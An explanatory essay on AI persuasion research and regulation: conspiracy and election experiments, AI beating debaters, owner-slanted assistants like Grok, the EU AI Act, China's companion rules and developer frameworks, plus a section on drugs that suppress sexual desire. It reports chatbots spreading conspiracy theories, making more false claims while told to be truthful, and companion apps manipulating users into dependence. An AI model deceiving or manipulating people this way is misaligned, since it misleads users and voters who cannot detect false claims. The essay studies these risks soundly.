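The first well-known result was hopeful. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The debate reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who began 80% sure would typically end up about 64% sure, and the effect was still there two months later.

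In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, covering 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. The reduction in the corrected data is still about 20%.

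Replications support the main result, although most come from overlapping teams. An independent one comes from the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments. Other studies have tried harder cases:

- Researchers tested 1,514 Americans who held conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Within days or weeks of each event, when few facts were available, a chatbot lowered belief by about 7 points out of 100. That was five to seven times the effect of a fact sheet, according to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*.
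- In *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, Rand and his co-authors report that a chatbot weakened such beliefs among 1,224 Americans. Those who had disliked Jews at the start also came to view them more favourably.
- The method works even when people think they are talking to a human, as the 955-person experiment in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found.

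The same tool can spread conspiracy theories. In 2026 Costello and a larger team had OpenAI's GPT-4o discuss a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did almost as well. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. A second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

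### Conversations before elections

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the usual effect of a video advert. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters less.

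The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Before the 2025 elections in those two countries, supporters of the opposing candidate moved by about 10 points. One explanation is that Americans had already heard nearly everything about Trump. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later, according to a reader's summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

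In all three countries, models made more false claims when they argued for the candidate on the right, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who discuss the results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, conclude that chatbots can spread inaccuracies unevenly because of the information they happen to contain. A model can therefore mislead one side's voters more than the other's even if nobody intended it to.

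### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest study of the question is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025). They had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

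A typical frontier model shifted agreement by about 10 points. The team varied the models' size, training, instructions and information about the participant to see what would increase the shift.

| Change | Shift without it (points) | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
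| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reply-picking software matters most for the spread of the technology. Trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, it predicts which reply would shift a person's opinion most. It raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, which matched an earlier version of GPT-4o. A small political group could therefore run a very persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's permission.

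More persuasive models were usually less accurate. Checkers rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of settings shifted beliefs by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and nearly 30% of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate.

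The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on both this study and the election study, told Science News that lies aren't more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A model that has to produce many facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts using inaccurate ones.

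### Against debate champions and canvassers

None of this showed that chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 British participants who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

For the human side, the team ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public to find the most persuasive, and recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The team let the debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000.

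| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters received coaching in two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI, read its instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Of the participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

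People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the team also tested whether persuasion changed donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity, increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

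In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the political questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no more generous with a second £1 than those who had talked to a canvasser.

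### Many claims, little tailoring

Tailoring arguments to a user's profile, a common fear about chatbots, made them little more persuasive in the 2025 study. Personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one. Chatbots can still respond to what users reveal in conversation. If someone types "I'm worried about my rent", the model can address that concern without knowing their age or party. The result only shows that a profile adds little to what the conversation already reveals.

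The number of checkable claims mattered far more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Techniques that political campaigners value, such as appealing to a listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Lin and colleagues likewise found that a model became far less persuasive when told not to use facts.

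The 2026 study tested this idea by making the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, or 54%, from about three to fewer than five. Yet they were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made 12. Human claims may be better chosen, or people may respond to something else in how a debater writes. No one knows why more claims help, either. Each might add a little, one might happen to suit the listener, or a long list might look like a strong case.

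The last possibility would be the most worrying, because people were bad at judging the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many of a persuader's claims were false and whether the listener thought the persuader had lied. People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The usual advice to look at the evidence doesn't help voters much if they can't tell which evidence is real.

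### From one conversation to an electorate

A shift of 10 points sounds enough to win almost any election, but it applies only to people who have the conversation. Let $r$ be the share of voters a chatbot reaches, $a$ the share of those who talk to it properly, $e$ the average shift per conversation, and $d$ the share of the shift that lasts until the vote. The shift across the whole electorate is then

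$$r \times a \times e \times d$$

Suppose 30 million people vote in a referendum. A month beforehand, the Yes campaign's chatbot texts a fifth of them, and one in ten of those has a proper conversation with it. If each conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 40% of that lasts a month, as in the 2025 study, average opinion among all voters is 0.08 points closer to Yes on voting day. If a one-point shift in the average means that one voter in 100 switches from No to Yes, the campaign gains 24,000 votes.

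Suppose a popular AI assistant argues for Yes when voters ask it about the referendum. If 60% of voters use it and half of those ask, 30% of voters hear its argument.

| Who has the conversation, and when | Share of voters | Share of the effect left | Votes switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| People the campaign texts, ten months before | 2% | 15% | 9,000 |
| People the campaign texts, a month before | 2% | 40% | 24,000 |
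| People the campaign texts, the day before | 2% | 100% | 60,000 |
| Users of the assistant, a month before | 30% | 40% | 360,000 |

For comparison, about 635,000 people switching sides would have reversed the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. An assistant that campaigned openly would probably lose users, and a subtle slant would presumably have less effect. But even if a subtle slant had an effect of 2 points per conversation instead of 10, it would switch 72,000 votes, three times as many as the texting campaign.

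The weakest assumption is that a change in rating points translates into votes. People don't have to vote in line with their ratings, and a firm opponent can move from 5 to 15 out of 100 and still vote No.

There are other reasons to think that the experiments overstate what a campaign could achieve:

- The participants had signed up for paid surveys. In the 2025 study they could have left after two exchanges and kept their fee, and they stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest. But someone who deletes every political text would never have been in the sample.
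- They heard one side. In a real campaign, the No side would have a chatbot too, and two equally good campaigns with equal reach would roughly cancel out.
- In the election study, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. This could make the results too low if it put people on their guard, or too high if it made them unusually willing to listen.

Because attention is scarce, a campaign may gain more from a short written message than from a more persuasive chatbot conversation. In the 2025 study, reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, compared with about 9 for a conversation with it. If the effects fade equally fast, the message has the larger total effect once it has one and a half times as many readers as the chatbot has conversations. Getting people to read 200 words is surely much easier than getting them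 to talk with a chatbot for nine minutes.

Repeated conversations might shift beliefs more than a single one does. If a voter talked to the same assistant every month, each conversation added 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated shift lasted until the next one, the shift would level off at about 17 points. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics, so the assistants people choose for themselves deserve more attention than the ones that text them.

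### Who sets the instructions

The owner of a popular assistant can change what it tells millions of people by editing a few lines of text. In July 2025 a user asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation. Musk called this idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates.

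The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that xAI's changes between May and July had moved more than half of the answers to the right, mainly those about government and the economy, and about a third to the left. However, owners don't completely control what their chatbots say. That May, Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and began publishing them afterwards.

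An experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues at the University of Washington suggests that changes like these affect users. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans use ChatGPT, either unmodified or with hidden instructions to answer as a liberal or a conservative. Some tasks were about obscure policies, and in another the participants divided a city's budget between services such as education and policing. Supporters of both parties moved towards the model's bias, even when it opposed their own. People who knew more about AI moved somewhat less. The sample was small, and participants had few firm opinions to defend on the unfamiliar topics.

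Governments can also shape chatbots' answers. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese company DeepSeek's app won't discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to buy only models that don't favour "ideological dogmas", and gave diversity policies as an example. The American order leaves companies free to sell other models to the public, so users who dislike the government's preferred answers have much more choice in America than in China. A ruler who wants loyal subjects could introduce a chatbot that nudges everyone's beliefs a little every week far more easily than a brain implant.

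Owners and governments both benefit from the privacy of these conversations. When a party shows a misleading advert on television, its opponents can see it and reply, but they can't reply to what an assistant told one voter. She may not remember which of its 37 claims changed her mind. Lie detection wouldn't necessarily help, since an assistant can steer her with true claims alone.

Users would gain power if they had AI advisers that worked for them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could help small charities compete with rich ones, and might leave citizens better informed if its claims were more accurate than the campaigning they replaced. A voter could paste a campaign's message into her own assistant and ask what was wrong with it. This would work only if she thought to ask, but Costello's finding suggests that it would, since a second conversation can undo a false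 belief.

She would still need a way to tell an honest adviser from a slanted one, and she couldn't rely on her own impression, because people in the experiments couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up. Outsiders are better placed to check, because they can put the same questions to an assistant thousands of times, as The New York Times did with Grok. They can also ask it to make the case for each side, then compare how many claims it offers for each and how many are true. They need to repeat these checks after every update, because an assistant's answers can change overnight, as Grok's did on Western civilisation.

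## Rules against manipulation by AI systems

Outsiders can check whether a chatbot is slanted, but that doesn't stop its owner from slanting it. The European Union has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and since July 2026 China has had special rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. A few AI developers have also set their own limits. In the United States, the constitutional right to free speech restricts what any such law could forbid.

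### What the European ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using a manipulative AI system, but only if the case has all of these elements:

- A prohibited technique. The system uses subliminal, deceptive or "purposefully manipulative" techniques. The Act doesn't define any of them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, explain that manipulative techniques typically exploit biases or psychological weaknesses.
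- An impaired decision. The technique makes someone much less able to decide on an informed basis, which includes understanding how the system might be influencing them.
- Changed behaviour. The person takes a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Regulators usually consider how the average member of the targeted group would react.
- Significant harm. The decision causes serious physical, psychological or financial harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

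The ban therefore doesn't apply when an AI system changes only what someone believes, for example if a chatbot tricks a man into thinking that the moon landings were faked and he does nothing about it. It probably does apply if the chatbot tricks him into thinking that chemotherapy is poison and he stops his treatment.

The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. A model may learn manipulative behavior from its training data, or because that behavior received better ratings during training. But the guidelines generally excuse a provider for accidental falsehoods if it has warned users about such errors and built in safeguards. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how lawmakers widened the ban beyond the Commission's original proposal during the negotiations. The ban now extends well beyond subliminal messages.

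Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or their social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require showing that a person's decision was impaired, since these people may already be less able to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children with virtual praise for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may still break Article 5(1)(a).

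### A truthful campaign bot

The ban wouldn't apply to a political party's chatbot that tells voters who runs it, uses only accurate facts and wins over many of the other side's supporters. The guidelines treat open, accurate argument as lawful persuasion and don't limit how effective it may be.

A rival party could object that the bot gives 37 true points for one side and none for the other. The EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly, but voters expect a party's bot to take the party's side. Even if the bot were misleading, the complaint would fail on harm, because voting for a different party isn't a physical, psychological or financial injury. A bot that lied to voters might escape the rules for the same reason. The guidelines do name elections as a context where serious harm is likely, so a regulator might try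 to stretch the concept of harm.

The EU's AI Act classes systems meant to influence people's votes as high-risk if voters deal with them directly. A separate EU regulation requires political advertisers to label their adverts and to get a person's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online. Neither rule would stop a bot from persuading a voter who had agreed to talk to it.

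### A companion app that fosters dependence

The guidelines describe two companion apps that would look much the same to a new user. One may be illegal because it uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to addiction-like use and even suicide. The other, which imitates human warmth to keep people interested, is legal because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A regulator has to know what happens to users to distinguish the two apps, because their advertising isn't enough.

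The company could find out, because app makers routinely compare two versions of a feature. When a user says goodnight, the first version of the app says goodnight back, and the second asks, "Are you leaving me already?" If 3% of 100,000 users become seriously depressed with the first version and 3.4% of another 100,000 do with the second, the second version has harmed about 400 people, and chance would almost never produce so large a difference. The average user would be fine either way, but the guidelines let regulators look at particular individuals when the average is a poor guide.

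Without such a comparison, the company could blame the harm on its users' private troubles, because under the guidelines a provider isn't responsible for causes outside its system that it could neither foresee nor control. A regulator would have an easier case if the users were children, since the Commission recommends extra caution for them and counts some harms to them as significant that adults might be expected to bear.

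### An assistant that shifts its users' values

An assistant that gradually makes people care more about their careers and less about their friends might well be using subliminal influence, because the guidelines say such influence can affect "value- and opinion-formation" without the person noticing. But the guidelines also exclude minor influence, and each conversation with this assistant has only a minor effect.

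If each conversation moved a user's answers by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, and none of this faded, five conversations a week would add up to a shift of 26 points in a year. A regulator who tested single conversations would probably miss the effect. If people's answers typically varied by about 25 points, reliably detecting a 0.1-point shift would take almost a million people in each of two groups. A year-long trial that randomly gave people one of two assistants could detect the accumulated shift with about 15 people in each group. Few regulators run experiments that long, so they would have to require the companies to run them.

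Harm is harder to establish. Anna used to want a quiet life near her friends. After two years with the assistant, she takes a demanding job in another city, earns a lot and says she is happy. She is worse off by her old values but better off by her new ones, and the Act gives no rule for deciding which set of values to use.

The Commission's examples suggest that officials would end up judging whether the new preference is a good one. A therapy chatbot may use subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it, but a chatbot that used the same techniques to make people want cigarettes would break the law.

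If the assistant made people more loyal to their government, it might cause none of the listed kinds of harm, even if it decided an election. The ban might not apply to a security service anyway, because the Act's exceptions, including the one for national security, also apply to its prohibitions, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes.

| Element | Truthful campaign bot | Companion app that fosters dependence | Assistant that shifts values |
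|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited technique | No, if it is open about its purpose | Yes, if it exploits guilt or loneliness | Probably, if users can't notice it |
| Impaired decision | No | Often | Hard to prove |
| Changed behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Significant harm | Not of a listed kind | For some users | Depends on whose values count |
| Likely result | Legal | Illegal if serious harm is likely | Probably legal in practice |

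### China's rules for artificial companions

China's rules cover AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. Five government bodies published them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, and they took effect on 15 July. They were partly meant to fill a gap in earlier Chinese AI rules, which dealt mainly with content, algorithms and data protection and gave little guidance on human-like services, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People had also begun to worry about emotional dependence and manipulation, especially of children and older adults.

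A December 2025 draft from the regulators would have banned chatbots from encouraging suicide and from using emotional manipulation or misleading information to push people into unreasonable decisions. It would also have barred providers from making addiction, control of users' psychology or the replacement of human company a design goal. Under that wording, a company that set out to make users dependent would break the rules before anyone got hurt, whereas the European ban would require a regulator to show that serious harm was likely.

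Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the final rules limit how models may behave and make providers liable for violations. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services* also lists Article 14 as an outright ban on certain services.

The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main enforcer, and it also censors the Chinese internet. The other four bodies include the police ministry. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper Economic Information Daily, lists both national security and individual rights among the rules' aims.

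The rules may well protect a lonely teenager from a company that profits from her attention, but they offer much less protection from the state. China's content rules forbid an AI companion to coax users into criticising the Communist Party, whether or not it manipulates them. But the regulator answers to the Party, so it would be unlikely to punish a company whose companion coaxed users into praising the Party.

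### Developers' own limits

Companies can also restrict manipulation before they release a model. OpenAI's first framework for dangerous capabilities, a trial version from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model at the highest level of persuasion risk could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed not to release a model that scored "high" or worse after safeguards.

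OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse.

The new framework focuses on harm that is sudden or irreversible and on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most persuasion doesn't fit that description, since it works slowly and much of its effect fades. But an election can give power to someone who then won't leave, which is hard to reverse even if voters later change their minds. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the removal of persuasion at the time, and the LessWrong essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework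 2.0* objected to dropping it entirely. AI has since out-argued champion debaters, the kind of result that could have forced a decision under the old rules.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) applies the threshold to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, reasonably resulting in severe harm. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

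Google DeepMind runs experiments on people to test its models for manipulation. In one experiment (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model explicitly steered to manipulate, or a model without explicit steering. They compared participants' attitudes before and after, and also tested their behaviour. They measured both how often a model tried to manipulate people and how well it succeeded. A model that manipulates only when told to needs different safeguards from one that does it unprompted.

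If a model reached the threshold, DeepMind would have to argue in writing that its safeguards were adequate before releasing it. The framework recommends less protection against theft for such a model than for one that could automate AI research, on the grounds that manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

The commitment has two large gaps. When DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider that other companies already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. If every developer reasoned that way, the most careless company would set the standard for all of them. The framework also deals mainly with misuse by outsiders, and its manipulation safeguards apply only to external releases. It says that background checks and access restrictions are enough to prevent misuse by insiders, but those wouldn't stop a company's leaders from using a persuasive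 model for their own political ends.

Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, partly makes up for OpenAI's change. It lists harmful manipulation, including the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. OpenAI and Google signed it, so OpenAI has agreed to assess a risk that its own framework no longer tracks. The code is voluntary, though, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the AI Act, but can propose its own way of doing so.

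Neither the companies' frameworks nor the code would cover most small models, even though some of these can be about as persuasive as much larger models when software picks their replies.

### Talk therapy and the American right to free speech

American lawmakers have less freedom to restrict persuasion. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court considered a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who treats clients only by talking to them, argued that the law violated her right to free speech.

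The Court agreed with her, eight to one, that Colorado was discriminating between viewpoints. The law let counsellors affirm a teenager's identity but not help the teenager try to change it. *The First Amendment in Therapy* explains that the Court also rejected Colorado's argument that it was only regulating professional conduct.

The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether the law survives strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this test, and SCOTUSblog reports that the Court strongly hinted that Colorado's would fail. More than two dozen states have full or partial bans on conversion therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling*. The American Medical Association opposes the practice, saying it may cause serious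 distress and hasn't been shown to work.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought Colorado was regulating medical care and that any effect on speech was incidental. As quoted by the legal news site CAFE, she wrote that Chiles "is not speaking in the ether; she is providing therapy to minors". In her view, a state may set standards for treatment whether it consists of words or pills. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the ruling weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy in general.

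The ruling matters for preference-altering technology because the Court gave the therapy the full protection of speech even though it aims to change what someone wants, rather than to convince them of a fact. The protection depends on the method, so a counsellor who tried to produce the same change with electric shocks couldn't rely on this decision.

Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but suggested a way for states to write safer laws. A law that singled out a subject without favouring either side of it might not face strict scrutiny. Her suggestion isn't binding, and nobody has tested it on AI, but it gives some idea of how different laws might fare:

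| Hypothetical American law | Does it favour one side? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots may not encourage users to oppose immigration | Yes | A court would almost certainly reject it |
| Chatbots may not try to change users' political views in any direction | No, but it singles out politics | Uncertain, and it would restrict a great deal of ordinary debate |
| Chatbots may not lie to get people's money | No | States can already punish fraud |
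| Chatbots must tell users that they aren't human | No | It has a good chance of surviving |

California has already taken the last approach. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires them to disclose that they are AI if a user might otherwise be misled, and to remind known minors to take a break at least every three hours.

Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to treat it as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with a Character.AI companion. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. Even if a program has no right to speak, its owner might claim one, and users might claim a right to receive its output.

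### Who decides which persuasion is legitimate

Supporters say these rules protect people's ability to run their own lives. The Commission's guidelines argue that manipulation reduces people to tools for someone else's ends. One person can't easily resist a company that has tried thousands of phrasings on millions of users and kept whatever worked. A teenager who can't stop talking to her companion app may have less free choice than one whose app isn't allowed to manipulate her into staying.

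The opposing worry is that whoever defines manipulation can silence opponents. In *Chiles*, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the people lose when government turns "prevailing opinion into enforced conformity". Most people would accept a chatbot that secretly steered them away from smoking, but not one that steered them towards it. They would disagree much more about a chatbot that made its users more religious, or less. An official deciding whether those users were harmed would have to judge which religious views are healthy.

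Rules about methods avoid some of this, because a regulator can check whether a chatbot lied about its owner, made up facts or carried hidden instructions without deciding whether its conclusions were right. The regulator can also apply a swap test. Before punishing an opposition party's bot for frightening pensioners about their savings, it should ask whether it would punish the governing party's bot for using the same words about the opposition. An independent court should ask the same question, because a regulator under political pressure may not answer it honestly.

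The same approach could close part of the gap in the European ban. A law could forbid companies from secretly instructing a general-purpose assistant to promote a candidate or a set of values, and could apply without proof of harm. It would cover an owner who edited the instructions overnight, but not a slant the model picked up in training, which outsiders would have to find by testing.

Rules about methods of persuasion would be least useful against a tool that could reliably persuade people with the truth. If a campaign bot openly gave accurate arguments and convinced nine in ten of its opponents, it would pass every check for deception. A regulator could still argue that the bot was manipulative, because the AI Act's preamble covers techniques that people can't resist even when they know about them. But a high success rate doesn't by itself make persuasion illegitimate, since a good mathematical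 proof also convinces nearly everyone who follows it and isn't considered manipulation.

Governments could instead limit the advantage such a tool gives one side. Many countries already require broadcasters to treat political parties fairly during elections, and they could require popular AI assistants to make an equally strong case for each side whenever a user asks about a vote. Regulators would have to decide which parties qualified, but they wouldn't have to judge which side deserved to win. In the United States, courts might strike down such a rule. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to newspapers that attacked them, because the government can't tell a newspaper what to print.

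## Drugs and implants that change desires

Drugs and implants act directly on the brain, whereas a chatbot has to change someone's mind with words, which the listener can question or ignore. A doctor who prescribes a pill also can't claim the free-speech protection that American judges gave to talk therapy. The main example of governments using drugs to change what people want is medication that lowers sexual offenders' sex drive. A 1996 California law requires it for some offenders. The scheme in England and Wales is voluntary, though ministers have considered making it compulsory.

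### How the drugs weaken desire

Doctors in England and Wales prescribe two kinds of drugs to sex offenders. Anti-androgens cut the body's production of testosterone or block its effects. *Medication in men who have committed sex offences*, an article in the BMJ, defines "chemical suppression" as reducing a man's testosterone to the level of a boy before puberty. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), better known as antidepressants, make more of the chemical messenger serotonin available between brain cells. Many people who take them for depression lose interest in sex. Doctors prescribe them to offenders partly for that side effect, and the drugs can also limit intrusive sexual thoughts, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*.

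Both kinds of drugs weaken desire without redirecting it. A man attracted to children usually remains attracted to them, but less intensely, and his sex drive tends to return when he stops treatment. A man who wants to keep his sex drive can undo much of the effect of an anti-androgen by taking black-market testosterone.

The drugs also suit only some offenders. Britain's Ministry of Justice told Parliament in *Sexual Offences* (2025) that the medication is for people with obsessive thoughts about sex and compulsive sexual behaviour. A man who rapes because he wants to dominate someone may be just as dangerous with a low sex drive. In an older answer, the ministry said that about 5% of known offenders might benefit, an estimate based on clinicians' opinions rather than research.

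### What the trials measured

One of the best trials comes from Sweden, where Valdemar Landgren and colleagues (2020) gave a single injection to 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had sought help. Half were assigned to degarelix, which shuts down testosterone production, and half to a placebo. The researchers scored each man's risk from 0 to 15, based on factors such as his preoccupation with sex and his self-control. Within two weeks, the average fell from 7.4 to 4.4 with the drug, and from 7.8 to 6.6 with the placebo.

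The trial measured risk factors rather than crimes. The men may also have guessed which injection they had received, because 22 of the 25 who got the drug had a skin reaction, compared with one of the 26 who got the placebo. Two men on the drug went into hospital with suicidal thoughts.

There is less evidence about reoffending. A 2015 Cochrane review found seven randomised trials with only 138 participants in total, and none tested SSRIs or newer testosterone-suppressing drugs like degarelix. In an Oregon study, none of the 79 men who took a testosterone-lowering drug on parole committed a new sexual offence, compared with nearly a fifth of the 55 men who never received the drug although evaluators had recommended it. The difference may not be due to the drug alone, because the men who took it may have been more cooperative in general, or their parole officers may have watched them more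 closely.

A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but it would have to be large. If 10% of untreated men reoffended within a few years and the drug halved that, researchers would need about 430 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Ministry of Justice says the British government is working with Nottingham Trent University on a randomised trial of SSRIs. The ministry also acknowledges that anti-androgens can have serious side effects, including weaker bones and depression.

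### An order in California, an offer in England

California was the first American state to pass a law of this kind. The law uses medroxyprogesterone acetate, a hormone that lowers testosterone in men and that millions of women take as a contraceptive.

| | California's 1996 law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | People convicted of certain sexual offences against children under 13 | Adult male prisoners with problematic sexual arousal |
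| Who decides | A judge may order it after a first conviction and must after a second | The prisoner and his doctor |
| Medical need | The law doesn't require any | A clinician has to find one |
| Consent | The offender acknowledges receiving information about side effects | The prisoner has to agree |
| If he refuses | He breaches his parole and may return to prison | He goes without the medication |

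Treatment in California starts a week before release and continues until prison officials show that it is no longer necessary. An offender can avoid the injections by choosing surgical castration. Because the law doesn't require a diagnosis, a judge might have to order the drug for a man it won't help.

The British scheme began at one prison, HMP Whatton, in 2007. In May 2025 the justice secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that it would expand to 20 prisons and told Parliament, "I am exploring whether mandating the approach is possible," as the Associated Press reported. In September 2025 her successor, David Lammy, said the expansion would make the drugs available to about 6,400 offenders, according to Scottish Legal News' *UK government to expand chemical castration trial for sex offenders*. If the 5% estimate applies to this group, about 320 would benefit.

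In July 2026 Lammy insisted that the expansion was going ahead, according to the Danish news report *Pædofile kastreres* (Madsen, 2026). GBC's *'Constructive discussions' with UK over measures being explored to tackle sexual offences* (2026) cites an August report in the Guardian that the scheme will grow from ten prisons to 20 in November and could be widely available by late 2028, but that ministers are re-evaluating whether to make treatment compulsory.

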